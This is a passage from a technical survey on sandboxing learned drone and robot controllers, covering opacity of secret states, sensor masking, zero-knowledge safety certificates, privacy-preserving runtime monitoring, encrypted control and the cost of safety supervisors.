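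This does not affect the original guarantee, which concerns an observer who sees only positions and does not know the controller. However, an early rejection would tell an informed observer who can detect it that the flight is not harmless. A drone from a harmless start begins at rest, so after nine steps it is flying at no more than 1.8 m/s on each axis, and the safety monitor accepts every such state. If the operator also leaves out the secrecy check on harmless flights, as Zhong and colleagues do in the car study, the first nine commands of a harmless flight are never rejected.

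A drone that starts from a secret state may already be flying at 0.85 m/s on each axis. If the network commands full thrust on both axes, the safety monitor rejects the sixth command, even if the security monitor accepted the first five. An observer who detects this rejection knows that the start was secret. The leak would therefore remain even if the operator removed the security monitor.

*Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) studies such leaks in finite systems where a supervisor permits or forbids events. It compares three assumptions about the observer.

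| What the observer knows about the supervisor | Can a designer compute a supervisor that keeps the secret? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, an earlier method covers all finite systems |
| Its complete decision rule, in advance | Only under extra assumptions; the general problem has been open for almost 20 years |
| Each decision, when the supervisor issues it | Yes, the paper gives a method for all finite systems |

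In the paper's example, the observer sees one event, after which the system could be in any of states 1 to 7. Only state 7 is secret. The observer then intercepts three decisions. The supervisor issues a decision whenever it detects an event, so at least three more events must have happened, which leaves only states 6 and 7. In the second decision, the supervisor forbade the only event that leads to state 6, so the system must be in state 7.

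The supervisor solves this by permitting every event at that point. A run to state 6 then produces the same three decisions as a run to state 7, so the observer cannot tell the two runs apart. Intervening less protects the secret in this case, so more intervention does not necessarily mean more secrecy.

To find such a supervisor, the method tracks the set of state estimates the observer might hold, since the supervisor and the observer may see different events. It removes every decision that could leave only secret states in the observer's estimate, then every decision that leads to a dead end. It finds a suitable supervisor whenever one exists. However, a system with n states can require about 2^(n·2ⁿ) sets of estimates for each possible decision. For n = 4, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although many of the sets may never occur in practice.

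### From certainty to likelihood

Even a twin that the real controller could produce may give little protection if it is unlikely. Suppose the controller in the example with two pads flies to the nearer pad 90% of the time and to the other pad 10% of the time. Both starts are equally likely. When a drone flies right, an informed observer's belief that it came from the secret start rises from 50% to 90%. The system is still opaque, because a drone from the harmless start sometimes flies right too. But the observer's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to

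−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If the controller chose the pad by tossing a coin, the observer would learn nothing from the flight, and their uncertainty would stay at 1 bit. The drone would fly to the farther pad half the time, which would add only 0.5 m to the average flight. In most tasks, secrecy reduces performance more than this, and the designer has to decide how much of a reduction to accept.

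### Training a controller to hide a secret

In the training method of Shi and colleagues, the designer sets a minimum level of performance. The observer knows the plant and the controller's decision rule, called its policy, but does not see the individual actions. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the task is to

maximise H(secret | observations; θ) subject to V(θ) ≥ ζ

where H is the conditional entropy, V is the expected total reward from the task, and ζ is the lowest acceptable reward. The training procedure combines these into a single function:

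L(θ, λ) = H(θ) + λ(V(θ) − ζ)

It repeatedly changes θ in the direction that increases L. It also raises the weight λ when the reward is below the minimum and lowers it when the reward is above it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up a reward for each step, but entropy can't be split into separate steps, because a late observation can change what an earlier one reveals. Shi and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of a whole sequence of observations. For each observation o, they build a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state j produces o and the system then moves to state i. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the probability of the sequence and lets them calculate how it changes with θ. There are usually too many sequences to list, so the program estimates the entropy from a sample. Under stated conditions, the training converges to a local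 optimum, which may not be the best possible policy.

A policy that remembers the past can hide a secret better than one that reacts only to the present state. In one example, a robot has two steps and can either wait or leave. If it leaves, it goes to place 1 or place 2 with equal probability and stays there. At each step, a sensor at that place detects it with probability 0.5. The goal is to hide whether the robot ends up at place 1.

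The best plan they describe is to wait for one step and then leave, so that a sensor has only one chance to detect the robot. The sensor detects it half the time, and the observer then knows where it is. Otherwise both places are equally likely, so the observer's average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. A robot without memory cannot follow this plan because it has no record of whether it has already waited. It has to leave with the same probability at each step, so it sometimes leaves too early and sometimes never leaves. According to their formula, it can achieve at most about 0.41 bits.

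The training method was tested, using policies without memory, on a simulated robot that moves on a grid for 12 steps. Each of five sensors detects the robot with probability 0.7 when it is in range. The robot earns a reward in certain goal cells, and its expected total reward had to be at least 0.3. In the first test, the secret was whether the robot ended in a secret cell. The trained policy left the observer with 0.888 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1, with a reward of 0.313. In the second test, the secret was which of three equally likely cells the robot had started from. The observer's uncertainty was 1.01 bits out of a possible 1.58, with a reward of 0.311.

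By Fano's inequality, which links entropy to guessing errors, these figures mean that even the best guess would be wrong at least 31% of the time in the first test and 23% in the second. Without any observations, a guess among the three starts would be wrong 67% of the time. The start was harder to hide because the robot had to pass through the sensors' ranges to reach a goal.

These results against an informed observer are promising, but they are averages estimated from simulated runs. The method also does not guarantee safety. Training discourages the robot from entering a dangerous cell only through the reward it loses when the cell immobilises it. An operator could add a safety supervisor, but its interventions would change the robot's behaviour, so the operator would have to recalculate the entropy.

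### Masking the sensors

Sometimes the operator cannot change how the plant moves but can control what the observer receives. A fitness app, for example, cannot tell its users where to run, but it can withhold some of their location data. In *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems*, Udupa, Shi and Fu (2025) train a mask, a rule for switching off sensors while the system runs. They assume the observer knows the rule and sees which sensor is off.

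The paper's main test simulates a robot that delivers equipment to one of three laboratories in a drug-research building. A competitor has access to four groups of sensors and wants to know whether the robot is in a laboratory after ten steps. Each group detects a robot within its range with probability 0.85. The mask can switch off one group at a time, at a cost that depends on the group. Before receiving any sensor data, the competitor has 0.904 bits of uncertainty and would guess wrong 32% of the time. The last column of the table follows from Fano's inequality.

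| Masking rule | Expected cost | Remaining uncertainty | Best guess is wrong at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0 | 0.168 bits | 2.5% of the time |
| Switch off a laboratory's sensors when the robot may be about to enter | 14 | 0.176 bits | 2.6% |
| Trained mask, budget of 35 | 34 | 0.527 bits | 12% |
| Trained mask, budget of 70 | 61 | 0.654 bits | 17% |

Switching off the sensors at the secret place hardly helps, probably because the competitor sees them go off and concludes that the robot is about to arrive.

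The trained mask often switches off sensors that the robot is nowhere near. In one run described by Udupa and colleagues, the robot is outside the range of every sensor, but the competitor thinks it might be in a cell covered by group D. If group D were on and reported nothing, the competitor could almost rule out that cell. The mask therefore switches group D off with about 98% probability, which keeps the cell plausible. This works even though the competitor sees the choice, because the mask makes the same choice for several possible robot positions.

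A drone operator could use such a mask only for sensors under their own control, such as cameras at a depot.

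## Checking safety and computing control without disclosing the state

An inspector who certifies the drone, a monitoring service that looks for violations and a cloud server that computes commands all play a part in running it, unlike the outside observers of the previous section. They normally work from data that the operator may want to keep secret, but cryptography can let them do their jobs without seeing these data.

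### Proving a statement without revealing the reason

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ada wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to Ada and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they were the same she would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

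The same idea works for statements about data. The prover publishes a commitment to the secret data and then answers random questions about it. In practice, a hash function usually generates the questions from the prover's own messages in a way the prover cannot steer. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### Model checking in zero knowledge

The scheme that Berrang and colleagues published in May 2026 keeps only a system's initial states and transitions secret. The public certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a whole number or infinity to each pair of a system state and a state of an automaton that tracks the requirement. For an ordinary safety requirement, the function only has to separate an invariant set from all other states, so the manufacturer in effect publishes an invariant set.

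For example, suppose a machine has five states, state 5 is unsafe, and the manufacturer publishes {1, 2, 3} as an invariant set. The inspector lists everything that would contradict this, namely a start in state 4 or 5, or a transition from 1, 2 or 3 to 4 or 5. The list contains two of the five possible starts and six of the 25 possible transitions. The manufacturer then proves that the secret model contains none of them. The inspector learns nothing about the other three starts and 19 transitions. If the manufacturer had published {1}, however, the inspector would know that the machine starts in state 1 and never leaves it.

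Ranking functions can also prove that something does not go on forever. One test system is a device that requests a connection, waits for an answer and tries again if none arrives. The function gives a whole-number upper limit on how much longer the device can wait, and every step spent waiting has to lower that limit. The limit cannot keep falling without reaching zero, so the device cannot wait forever.

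Berrang and colleagues offer two methods for the secret part of the proof. The listing method encodes the transitions as a polynomial p(x). Every conceivable transition has its own value of x, and p is 1 there if the model contains the transition and 0 if it does not. The forbidden transitions are all absent exactly when

p(x) = q(x) · z(x)

for some polynomial q, where z is a public polynomial that is zero at the forbidden values and nowhere else. The inspector checks this equation at a single hidden point, without learning p or q. Two different polynomials agree at relatively few points, so a false equation almost certainly fails the check. Anyone who knew the hidden point could forge proofs, so the method needs a trustworthy setup, for example one in which many parties generate the point jointly.

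A system with n states has n² conceivable transitions, which makes the listing method slow for large systems. The rule method avoids the list, but only works if the system's variables are whole numbers and its rules are linear inequalities. Suppose x is a drone's position in metres, the public invariant set contains all positions up to 10, and the secret rule for the next position x′ is 2x′ ≤ x + 8. The drone could leave the set only if

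2x′ ≤ x + 8, x ≤ 10 and x′ ≥ 11

all held at once. Adding the first two inequalities and subtracting twice the third gives 0 ≤ −4, which is impossible. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are therefore a complete proof that the drone stays in the set. By a theorem called Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other. The manufacturer keeps the multipliers secret too, and proves in zero knowledge that they are not negative and lead to a contradiction.

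One set of multipliers covers every position, so the time depends on the number of rules, not the number of states. The table shows results from a machine with 32 virtual processors and a two-hour limit.

| Test system | States (about) | Listing method: list, prove, check | Rule method: prove, check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request, small | 780 | 57 s, 6 s, 0.6 s | 1 min, 10 s |
| Connection request, large | 33,000 | too large | 1 min, 10 s |
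| Obtaining a network address, small | 3,600 | 31 min, 1 min, 38 s | 25 min, 3 min |
| Obtaining a network address, large | 2 million | too large | 25 min, 3 min |
| Scheduler for four programs | 320 | 1 min, 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 68 min, 8 min |
| Scheduler for five programs | 1,200 | 33 min, 12 s, 3 s | out of memory |

The scheduler is difficult for the rule method because it has few states but many combinations of rules. With five programs, the manufacturer has to refute 38,427 sets of inequalities.

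The drone's equations from the first section are linear, so the rule method might suit a drone with a linear controller if the designer rounds positions and velocities to whole numbers. The method is much harder to apply to a ReLU network, which could need a separate rule for each of the many combinations of units that are on or off.

### Proving that a hidden network is robust

A network is locally robust at a given input if no input within a small distance changes its decision. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) prove local robustness in *Certified but Private* without revealing the network's weights. They are a different group from the Zhong and colleagues who built the sandbox. Their system, PANDA, bounds each unit between two straight lines, as in the method described earlier.

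The owner first runs this calculation in the ordinary way, including a search for good lines, and then proves in zero knowledge only that the lines and the arithmetic are valid. For a ReLU unit, this takes a few simple checks. For a unit with an S-shaped graph, checking four points is enough to show that the line stays above or below the curve throughout the interval. The gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points.

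The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters and recognise handwritten digits. With ReLU units, a proof for one image took 226 seconds on one processor core, about 500 times as long as the same calculation without cryptography, and checking it took under 10 seconds. With S-shaped units, proofs took about five and a half minutes and checks about 14 seconds. For a much smaller network that classifies actions for a lunar lander, the proof took 37 seconds and the check took 1.5 seconds.

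The test software used versions of the cryptographic building blocks that do not yet hide everything. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues estimate that the fully private versions would increase the proving time only by a small factor. The proof also applies to a network with rounded numbers. In the tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that the ordinary calculation had confirmed, but nobody has proved that rounding never affects the result. A competing system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously, but Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues report that it is slower and produces larger proofs. PANDA also reveals the number and size of the layers, although an owner could disguise these with dummy units.

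A robust controller is not necessarily safe. A drone controller that always commands full thrust to the right is robust, because no change in its input alters its command, but it flies the drone out of its permitted area. A robustness proof also covers only inputs near one given input and a single evaluation of the network, whereas safety depends on the states the plant reaches over many steps.

PANDA can, however, prove bounds on a network's outputs over a box of inputs, which a verifier of the whole loop needs. If the plant's equations are public, an inspector could divide an invariant set into boxes, obtain a proven bound on the command for each box, and check openly that the plant stays in the set. For a network like the lunar lander's, 10,000 boxes would take about 100 hours on one core. But the 10,000 public bounds would roughly show how the controller behaves, which its owner may want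 to hide.

### When a valid certificate misleads

A cryptographic proof guarantees only the statement it proves, which may be narrower than what the customer has in mind. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrated this for certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy in training. Many such schemes test the hidden model on a fixed set of data. A dishonest provider who knows these data in advance can construct training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the cryptography worked correctly, but the proof covered only the audit data, so a model could pass with 99% accuracy on those data and reach only about 30% on new data of the same kind.

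Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to test with data independent of the model and its training data. For example, the provider could commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases.

They do not discuss model checking or PANDA. A proof that covers every transition of a model does not depend on a sample, so this attack does not work against it. Robustness proofs could have a similar weakness if the owner knows in advance which inputs the auditor will choose, because the network might be robust on those inputs and no others.

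The provider could also certify one model and then use another. The commitment makes this detectable, but only if the provider later proves that each output came from the committed model. The drone would require ten such proofs a second.

### Monitoring a system without seeing its data

Instead of certifying a design in advance, one can monitor the system while it runs. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes protocols in which a monitor learns only whether the system has broken a rule at each step. The monitor does not see the measurements, or even the stored values used to check the rule, such as a running count of people in a building.

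The basic tool is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. The operator writes the rule as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random keys for each wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, the operator prepares a shuffled table of four encrypted rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the key for the correct output, and only someone with both matching input keys can decrypt it. The monitor receives one key for each input wire, so it can open one row per gate and obtain the next key without knowing whether that key stands for 0 or 1. It can read only the value of the final wire, which is the verdict. The keys for the rule's memory then serve as inputs at the next step, so the operator sends only one message per step.

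In one version of the protocol, both parties know the rule. In the other, only the monitor knows it, and the operator learns just the number of gates. A secret rule makes it harder to game the monitoring. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of English hospitals that reorganised to meet targets and in one case neglected patients as a result.

Hiding the rule is slow, however, because the operator has to do many calculations with very large numbers. On a personal computer, rules with about 90 to 150 gates took 0.23 to 0.30 seconds per step. A rule that compares the numbers of two types of employee in a building needed 7,127 gates and took 19 seconds. A drone flying at 3 metres per second would cover 57 metres in that time, so the protocol suits daily or monthly audits better than emergency intervention.

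*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by dividing the monitor among several computers. The operator splits each measurement into random pieces, called shares, and sends one to each computer. For example, the number 77 could become 200, 19 and 114, which add up to 333, or 77 if the numbers wrap around at 256. Any two of the shares look random without the third. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares of them. Multiplications and comparisons require the computers to exchange messages, but still take much less work than with garbled circuits. Finally, the computers combine only their shares of the verdict.

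The table compares the times per step. The rules in each row are similar but not always identical.

| Subject of the rule | One monitor, secret rule | Three monitoring computers |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 0.23–0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| People in a building | 19 s | 0.07–0.18 s |
| Locks in a computer program | 20 s | 0.16–1.27 s |
| Car that must stay inside an expanding zone | – | 0.06–0.18 s |

The rule for the car is closest to a drone's safety limit. The monitor receives the car's movement at each step, adds it to a secret position and checks whether the car is still within a permitted distance, which grows with time up to a maximum. With four coordinates, this took 0.063 seconds, which would fit within the drone's time step of 0.1 seconds.

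This speed requires trust in the monitoring computers. In the experiments, Karimi and colleagues assumed that no two of the three computers pool their information. If one company runs all three, it can reconstruct every measurement.

Both works also assume that all parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more from the messages they receive. In the garbled-circuit version, a dishonest operator could prepare tables that always produce the verdict "no violation". The operator could also enter false measurements, which no protocol of this kind can detect by itself.

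A secret rule creates a risk for the operator too, because the monitor can choose any rule. It could count "the drone started at the bank" as a violation, and the verdict would then reveal whether the drone started there. The operator could not notice this in advance, so a secret rule is acceptable only if the operator trusts the monitor or someone else who has approved the rule.

Henzinger and colleagues describe an older approach by Banno and colleagues in which an outside server checks encrypted data and only the monitored system learns the verdict. This suits someone who wants to outsource the checking, but it cannot reassure an inspector.

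### Control on encrypted measurements

A server can also compute commands from measurements it cannot read. Many recent schemes hide each number with a mask and a little random noise. A toy version uses the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and wraps around after 999. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the sensor wants to encrypt the number 3. It multiplies 3 by 100, picks a random number, say 123, and some noise, say 2, and calculates

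123 × 7 + 300 + 2 = 1,163

which wraps around to 163. The encrypted number is the pair (123, 163). The actuator knows the key, so it can subtract 123 × 7 from 163. After wrapping around, the result is 302, which it rounds to 300 and reads as 3.

Suppose the sensor also encrypts 4, using the random number 250 and noise of −1. This gives (250, 149). The server adds the two pairs and returns (373, 312), which the actuator decrypts to 701 and reads as 7. The server has added 3 and 4 without decrypting either number. Real keys are much longer. The smallest setting used in *Co-Design of Cryptographic Parameters and Delay-Aware Feedback Gain for Encrypted Control Systems* (Jang, 2026) has a key of 4,096 numbers, and its arithmetic wraps around at a number with 109 binary digits.

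The toy version also shows two ways encrypted arithmetic can fail. The noise grows with each calculation, and once it reaches 50, the actuator rounds to the wrong number. The other failure is overflow, which occurs when a result is too large. The toy version has room only for results from 0 to 9, so 7 + 4 would come out as 1.

A controller without memory starts with freshly encrypted measurements at each step, so these problems do not build up. A dynamic controller, which has a memory, uses its earlier results again and again. Suppose it updates its memory m with each measurement y by the rule

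m(k+1) = 0.9 m(k) + y(k)

The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the server multiplies by 9 instead of 0.9, which makes the result ten times too large. After k steps, the stored number is 10^k times too large, although the value it represents may still be small. This factor alone would exceed 109 binary digits after 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds at ten steps a second. The noise also grows ninefold with each multiplication. An ordinary computer would drop the surplus digits, but doing this under encryption takes a lot of computation because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication.

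In bootstrapping, the server removes most of the noise from an encrypted number by carrying out the decryption in encrypted form, but this takes a lot of computation. The designer can instead reset the memory at regular intervals, though this disturbs the control. Sometimes the designer can rewrite the controller so that it multiplies its memory only by whole numbers. The designer can also replace the memory with a fixed number of recent measurements, which the sensor encrypts afresh.

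### Why delay can make a plant unstable

Encryption takes time, and encrypted numbers are large. In Jang's smallest setting, one encrypted number occupies about 56 kilobytes, compared with 8 bytes for an ordinary number. The command therefore arrives after the plant has left the state that the sensor measured.

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a drone is 1 metre to the right of its target, and at each step the controller moves it back by the full measured distance. Without delay, it reaches the target in one step. If each command uses the previous step's measurement, and the drone was also at 1 metre one step earlier, its positions are

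1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …

and it never settles. If the controller corrected 20% more than the measured distance, the swings would grow. If it corrected only half, the drone would settle, but more slowly than it could without delay.

Jang simulated a plant that behaves like one axis of the drone, with a measurement every 25 milliseconds. Three encryption settings met the same security standard, with delays of at most 19, 81 and 304 milliseconds. Only the 19-millisecond delay fitted between two measurements. For the setting with the 81-millisecond delay, Jang's formula implies that sending the data over a connection of 250 megabits per second would alone take slightly more than 25 milliseconds.

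Jang then compared two controllers designed without regard to delay. The more aggressive one became unstable at a delay of about 14 milliseconds, three quarters of the limit for the smallest setting. Jang proved that the gentler one remains stable for every constant delay up to the limit. The proof does not cover delays that vary from step to step, which are common on a shared network. Jang recommends choosing the encryption and the controller together, because a controller that works well without encryption may fail with it.

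### Two experiments with real hardware

*Safety and Security* (July 2026) tests encrypted control on a small laboratory device in which a fan bends a flexible strip. The controller measures the bend and sets the fan speed every 10 milliseconds. It is based on predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and chooses the best command that respects the device's limits. For this device, this reduces to 14 linear formulas, each valid for a different range of states. It is hard to determine which range an encrypted state is in, so the researchers replaced all 14 formulas with a single polynomial of degree 3.

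They also reduced the computation on encrypted data by having the sensor calculate the state's square and cube before encrypting them. The server then only has to multiply each power by an encrypted coefficient and add the results, which took 3.3 to 3.4 milliseconds on average and at most 6.3 milliseconds. These times do not include encryption, decryption or transmission to a distant server, which account for a large part of the delay in Jang's calculation. The controller withstood two half-second disturbances during a 30-second test.

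The polynomial also performed noticeably worse than the original predictive controller. Its objective value, which combines deviations from the target with the effort of correcting them, differed by 56%. This loss comes from simplifying the controller to suit the encryption, so a faster computer would not remove it.

The guarantee that the device stays stable and within its limits comes from the design of the controller, which treats rounding errors as a disturbance of limited size. The encryption contributes nothing to it. Readers cannot confirm the guarantee from the printed numbers. The command must not exceed 1, but with the printed coefficients it would exceed 1 once the state is more than about 0.43 from zero, probably because the coefficients and the limit are in different units.

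Lois, Sabo and colleagues connected a real controller to a simulated nuclear reactor in *Employing a Hardware-in-the-Loop Approach to Realize a Fully Homomorphic Controller* (June 2025). The controller ran on a BeagleBone Black, a small computer with a 1-gigahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. It compared the temperature of the coolant leaving one reactor core with the desired temperature and moved the control rods in proportion to the difference. The measured temperature, the desired temperature and the controller's gain were all encrypted. The simulation's other controllers were unchanged.

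Much of the engineering effort went into communication. The equipment used Modbus, an industrial protocol that carries at most 252 bytes of data per message, so the researchers had to split each encrypted number into many messages and reassemble it at the other end. An encrypted number as large as Jang's would need 222 messages. Lois and colleagues define the loop's delay as the full time from measurement to command, including encryption, transmission, computation and decryption, which is more useful for judging stability than the computing time alone. Coolant temperature changes much more slowly than a drone's position, so a reactor can tolerate longer delays.

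### What encryption leaves unprotected

Lois and colleagues assume an attacker who only listens, but they also write that encryption protects the integrity of the signals. This kind of encryption does not do so by itself, because the property that lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers also lets an attacker change them. In the toy version, an attacker who adds 100 to the second number of the pair (123, 163) turns the encrypted 3 into an encrypted 4 without knowing the key or either value. An operator who fears tampering needs an additional check, such as the verifiable computations mentioned in the first section.

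Encryption does not make a bad controller safe. If the original controller steers a drone into a wall, the encrypted version does too, and the delay that encryption adds may make the controller less safe. Encryption also does not hide the drone's flight from onlookers, so keeping its starting point secret still requires opacity.

An operator could combine encrypted control with a sandbox on board the drone. The drone has to decrypt each command, so its supervisor can check the decrypted command as usual and switch to the fallback controller if the command is unsafe, would reveal the secret starting point or arrives too late. The sandbox's guarantees would then hold even if the server were dishonest.

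## Measuring what the checks cost

A supervisor that rejected every command would keep the drone safe and its secret hidden, but the learned controller would then be useless. To judge a sandbox, an operator needs to know five costs as well as the guarantee:

- **Rejected commands:** the share of the learned controller's commands that the supervisor replaces. The rest is the acceptance rate.
- **Loss on the task:** for a drone that follows targets, the extra distance from the target when the sandbox is on. Both sets of flights need the same starts and targets.
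- **States given up:** the share of recoverable states that the supervisor excludes. A state is recoverable if some controller could keep the plant safe from there.
- **Computation in advance:** the hours needed to compute the fallback and the certificates. Retraining the network does not add to this cost, but changing the drone does.
- **Delay per step:** the longest time from measurement to command, compared with the time between measurements. An average is not enough, because one late command can matter.

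### How the required probability of safety sets the amount of intervention

The Safe-visor sandboxes of 2019 to 2023 let the designer choose how much risk to accept. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe AI*, call the required probability of safety η. (The earlier Safe-visor papers that use this letter give it the opposite meaning, the tolerated probability of a violation, so an η of 0.01 there corresponds to 0.99 here.)

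In the experiment, a quadrotor follows a ground vehicle and must stay within 0.5 m of it on each of two axes for one minute. On one axis, an extra rule tightens the limit for two steps whenever the quadrotor has been within 0.3 m. Motion-capture cameras in the laboratory give the supervisor the full state. For each axis, the supervisor also tracks a simplified copy of the system with 2,000 possible combinations of position and velocity.

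A command has to pass two tests. The closeness test checks that the quadrotor and the simplified copy would stay close together, because the guarantee is computed on the copy. The probability test then requires

C₁ · C₂ ≥ η

where C₁ is a lower bound on the probability of getting safely through the steps so far. C₂ is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe until the end if the quadrotor carries out the proposed command and the fallback controls it from then on. Both bounds assume that the vehicle moves in the worst possible way.

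Suppose η is 0.99 and C₁ is 0.994. A command with a C₂ of 0.997 passes because the product is 0.991, but one with a C₂ of 0.995 fails because the product is 0.989. With η at 0.98 both would pass, and with η at 0.999 neither would. The supervisor counts past risks even though the flight has been safe so far, because η applies to the whole flight.

The fallback limits how high η can be. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a heater that has to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours with a probability of at least 99%. In a million simulated runs, the fallback alone succeeded 99.18% of the time. Because the fallback is designed to make this probability as high as possible, a requirement of 99.5% could not have been met. The 99% requirement left a margin of 0.18 percentage points for letting the untrusted controller act. With the sandbox, the success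 rate was 99.02%, so the supervisor used nearly all of that margin.

None of the Safe-visor experiments repeats a test with different values of η, so they do not show how many more commands a supervisor would accept if more risk were allowed.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

The table shows the results for the quadrotor that follows a vehicle, with a separate figure for each axis when the results differ between axes. The random commands come from an earlier version of the study, in which Zhong and colleagues used a slightly different starting state and a vehicle that also moved at random.

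| Source of the commands | Accepted | Safe with the sandbox | Safe without it | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, simulation | 70.5%, 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 2.4 ms |
| Trained network, simulation | 92.8%, 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 3.1 ms, 3.3 ms |
| Trained network, real quadrotor | 2.5%, 8.0% | 100% | 0% | 4.2 ms, 3.4 ms |

The supervisor accepted 70% of the commands from a random number generator but at most 8% of those from a trained network on the real quadrotor. A high acceptance rate therefore does not mean that the sandbox preserves useful behaviour.

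Many of the rejected random commands were probably not dangerous either. The printed numbers imply that the closeness test rejects any acceleration above about 1.9 metres per second squared when the quadrotor and its simplified copy are in the same state. The random commands went up to 2.5, so about a quarter of them would fail this test wherever the quadrotor was.

In the simulations with the trained network, all 10,000 flights stayed safe even without the sandbox, so the 7 to 8% of commands that the supervisor rejected would have done no harm in those flights. The supervisor rejected them because the vehicle might have moved more dangerously than it did.

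On the real quadrotor, the low acceptance rate may have had little effect on task performance, because the fallback had to keep the quadrotor within 0.5 m of the vehicle, which was most of the task. In the study with the secret start, where the acceptance rate was 30.78%, the fallback ignored the targets, so each rejection could take the drone further from completing its task.

The percentages for the real quadrotor also seem to come from very little flight time. A one-minute flight has 600 steps, and 2.5% and 8.0% of 600 are exactly 15 and 48 commands, which suggests there was one flight with the sandbox.

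A traffic-light experiment in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* shows that rejecting a command may not change the action taken. The untrusted controller alternated between red and green, and the supervisor accepted 8.5% of its commands. Half the commands were red, so at least 41% of all commands were red lights that the supervisor rejected. Red was the safest choice because the aim was to limit the number of cars on the road, so the fallback would presumably have chosen it too. The supervisor probably rejected these commands because earlier risks had used up the allowance, in which case even a command identical to the fallback's can fail the test.

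An average acceptance rate also doesn't show when the rejections happen. In *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, a trained network controls the speed of an electric motor for seven minutes. The supervisor accepted 84.73% of its commands, and all 100,000 simulated runs were safe, whereas none were safe without the sandbox. For 12% of the time, the target speed was just inside a safety limit. If the supervisor had rejected every command during that period and only a few at other times, the acceptance rate could have been the same, even though the network would have had no control during that part of its task.

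The acceptance rate is more informative when reported with the loss on the task and the average difference between the proposed command and the one the plant received. That difference is zero for the red lights and large when the fallback brakes a drone that should be speeding up.

### States given up and computation in advance

The drone with the secret start can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it could recover from more than 99% of the states within its position and speed limits. Its supervisor's invariant set contains only about 26% of these recoverable states, so the share given up, calculated from the printed numbers, is about 74%.

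Much of this loss comes from the set's shape. An ellipsoid can fill at most 31% of a four-dimensional box, and at most 0.03% of a twelve-dimensional one. These percentages measure volume, so every state counts equally, although a drone visits some states far more often than others. A supervisor that has to estimate the state must exclude more states to leave room for estimation error.

In the motor experiment, the designer can recover states by using a finer grid. Once the motor is near its normal speed, it must stay within a band 1.57 radians per second wide. With a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the real motor may differ from the simplified copy by up to 0.50 radians per second, so the copy has to stay that far from both edges and can use only 36% of the band. With 60 by 60 cells, the possible difference falls to 0.076 radians per second and the copy can use 90%. The average time per check rises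 from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds, still well below the motor's 20-millisecond time step.

The computation done in advance is a larger obstacle to fine grids. For the quadrotor that follows a vehicle, it took about 1.2 hours for one axis and 5.2 hours for the axis with the extra rule. The automaton that tracks this rule has four states in which no violation has happened yet, compared with one for the simple limit, so the program had about four times as many combinations to work through. Zhong and colleagues note that separate processors could share this work, although their code does not yet do so.

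They also kept the computation small by treating the two axes separately. A joint grid with the same spacing would have four million cells (2,000 × 2,000).

### Keeping the network away from the supervisor

In the quadrotor tests, the network and the supervisor ran on the same desktop computer. On board a drone, a hypervisor can keep the two in separate virtual machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* measures the delays in this setup on a single circuit board.

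One test used an upright pendulum that falls over unless a motor constantly corrects it. The controller had to issue a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network, computing a command and returning it took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest case left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. The supervisor's check of the pendulum's stability took less than 0.001 milliseconds, so it added almost no delay.

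The tight schedule weakened the guarantee. One bad command could in principle take the pendulum from a recoverable state to one from which the fallback cannot save it. To rule this out, the supervisor would have to predict the next state before accepting a command, a step the researchers left out partly because time and computing resources were limited. They never saw such a failure and had chosen a cautious set of recoverable states, but they have no proof that it cannot happen.

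The second test used a wheeled robot with a laser scanner that took measurements every 100 milliseconds. More than 99% of the messages between the two virtual machines made the round trip within 0.01 milliseconds, so the separation added almost no delay. In 3,000 measurements, the whole cycle always finished before the next scan.

The safety functions ran in their own virtual machine, which occupied one of the four processor cores for the pendulum and two of four for the robot. Each sensor and network connection had to be assigned to one of the two virtual machines, which complicated design and debugging. The researchers have not yet measured the extra power consumption, which shortens a drone's flight.

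### A time budget for 0.1-second steps

Suppose a drone with this kind of sandbox needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. The designer can give each operation a time allowance and check whether they add up to 100 milliseconds or less.

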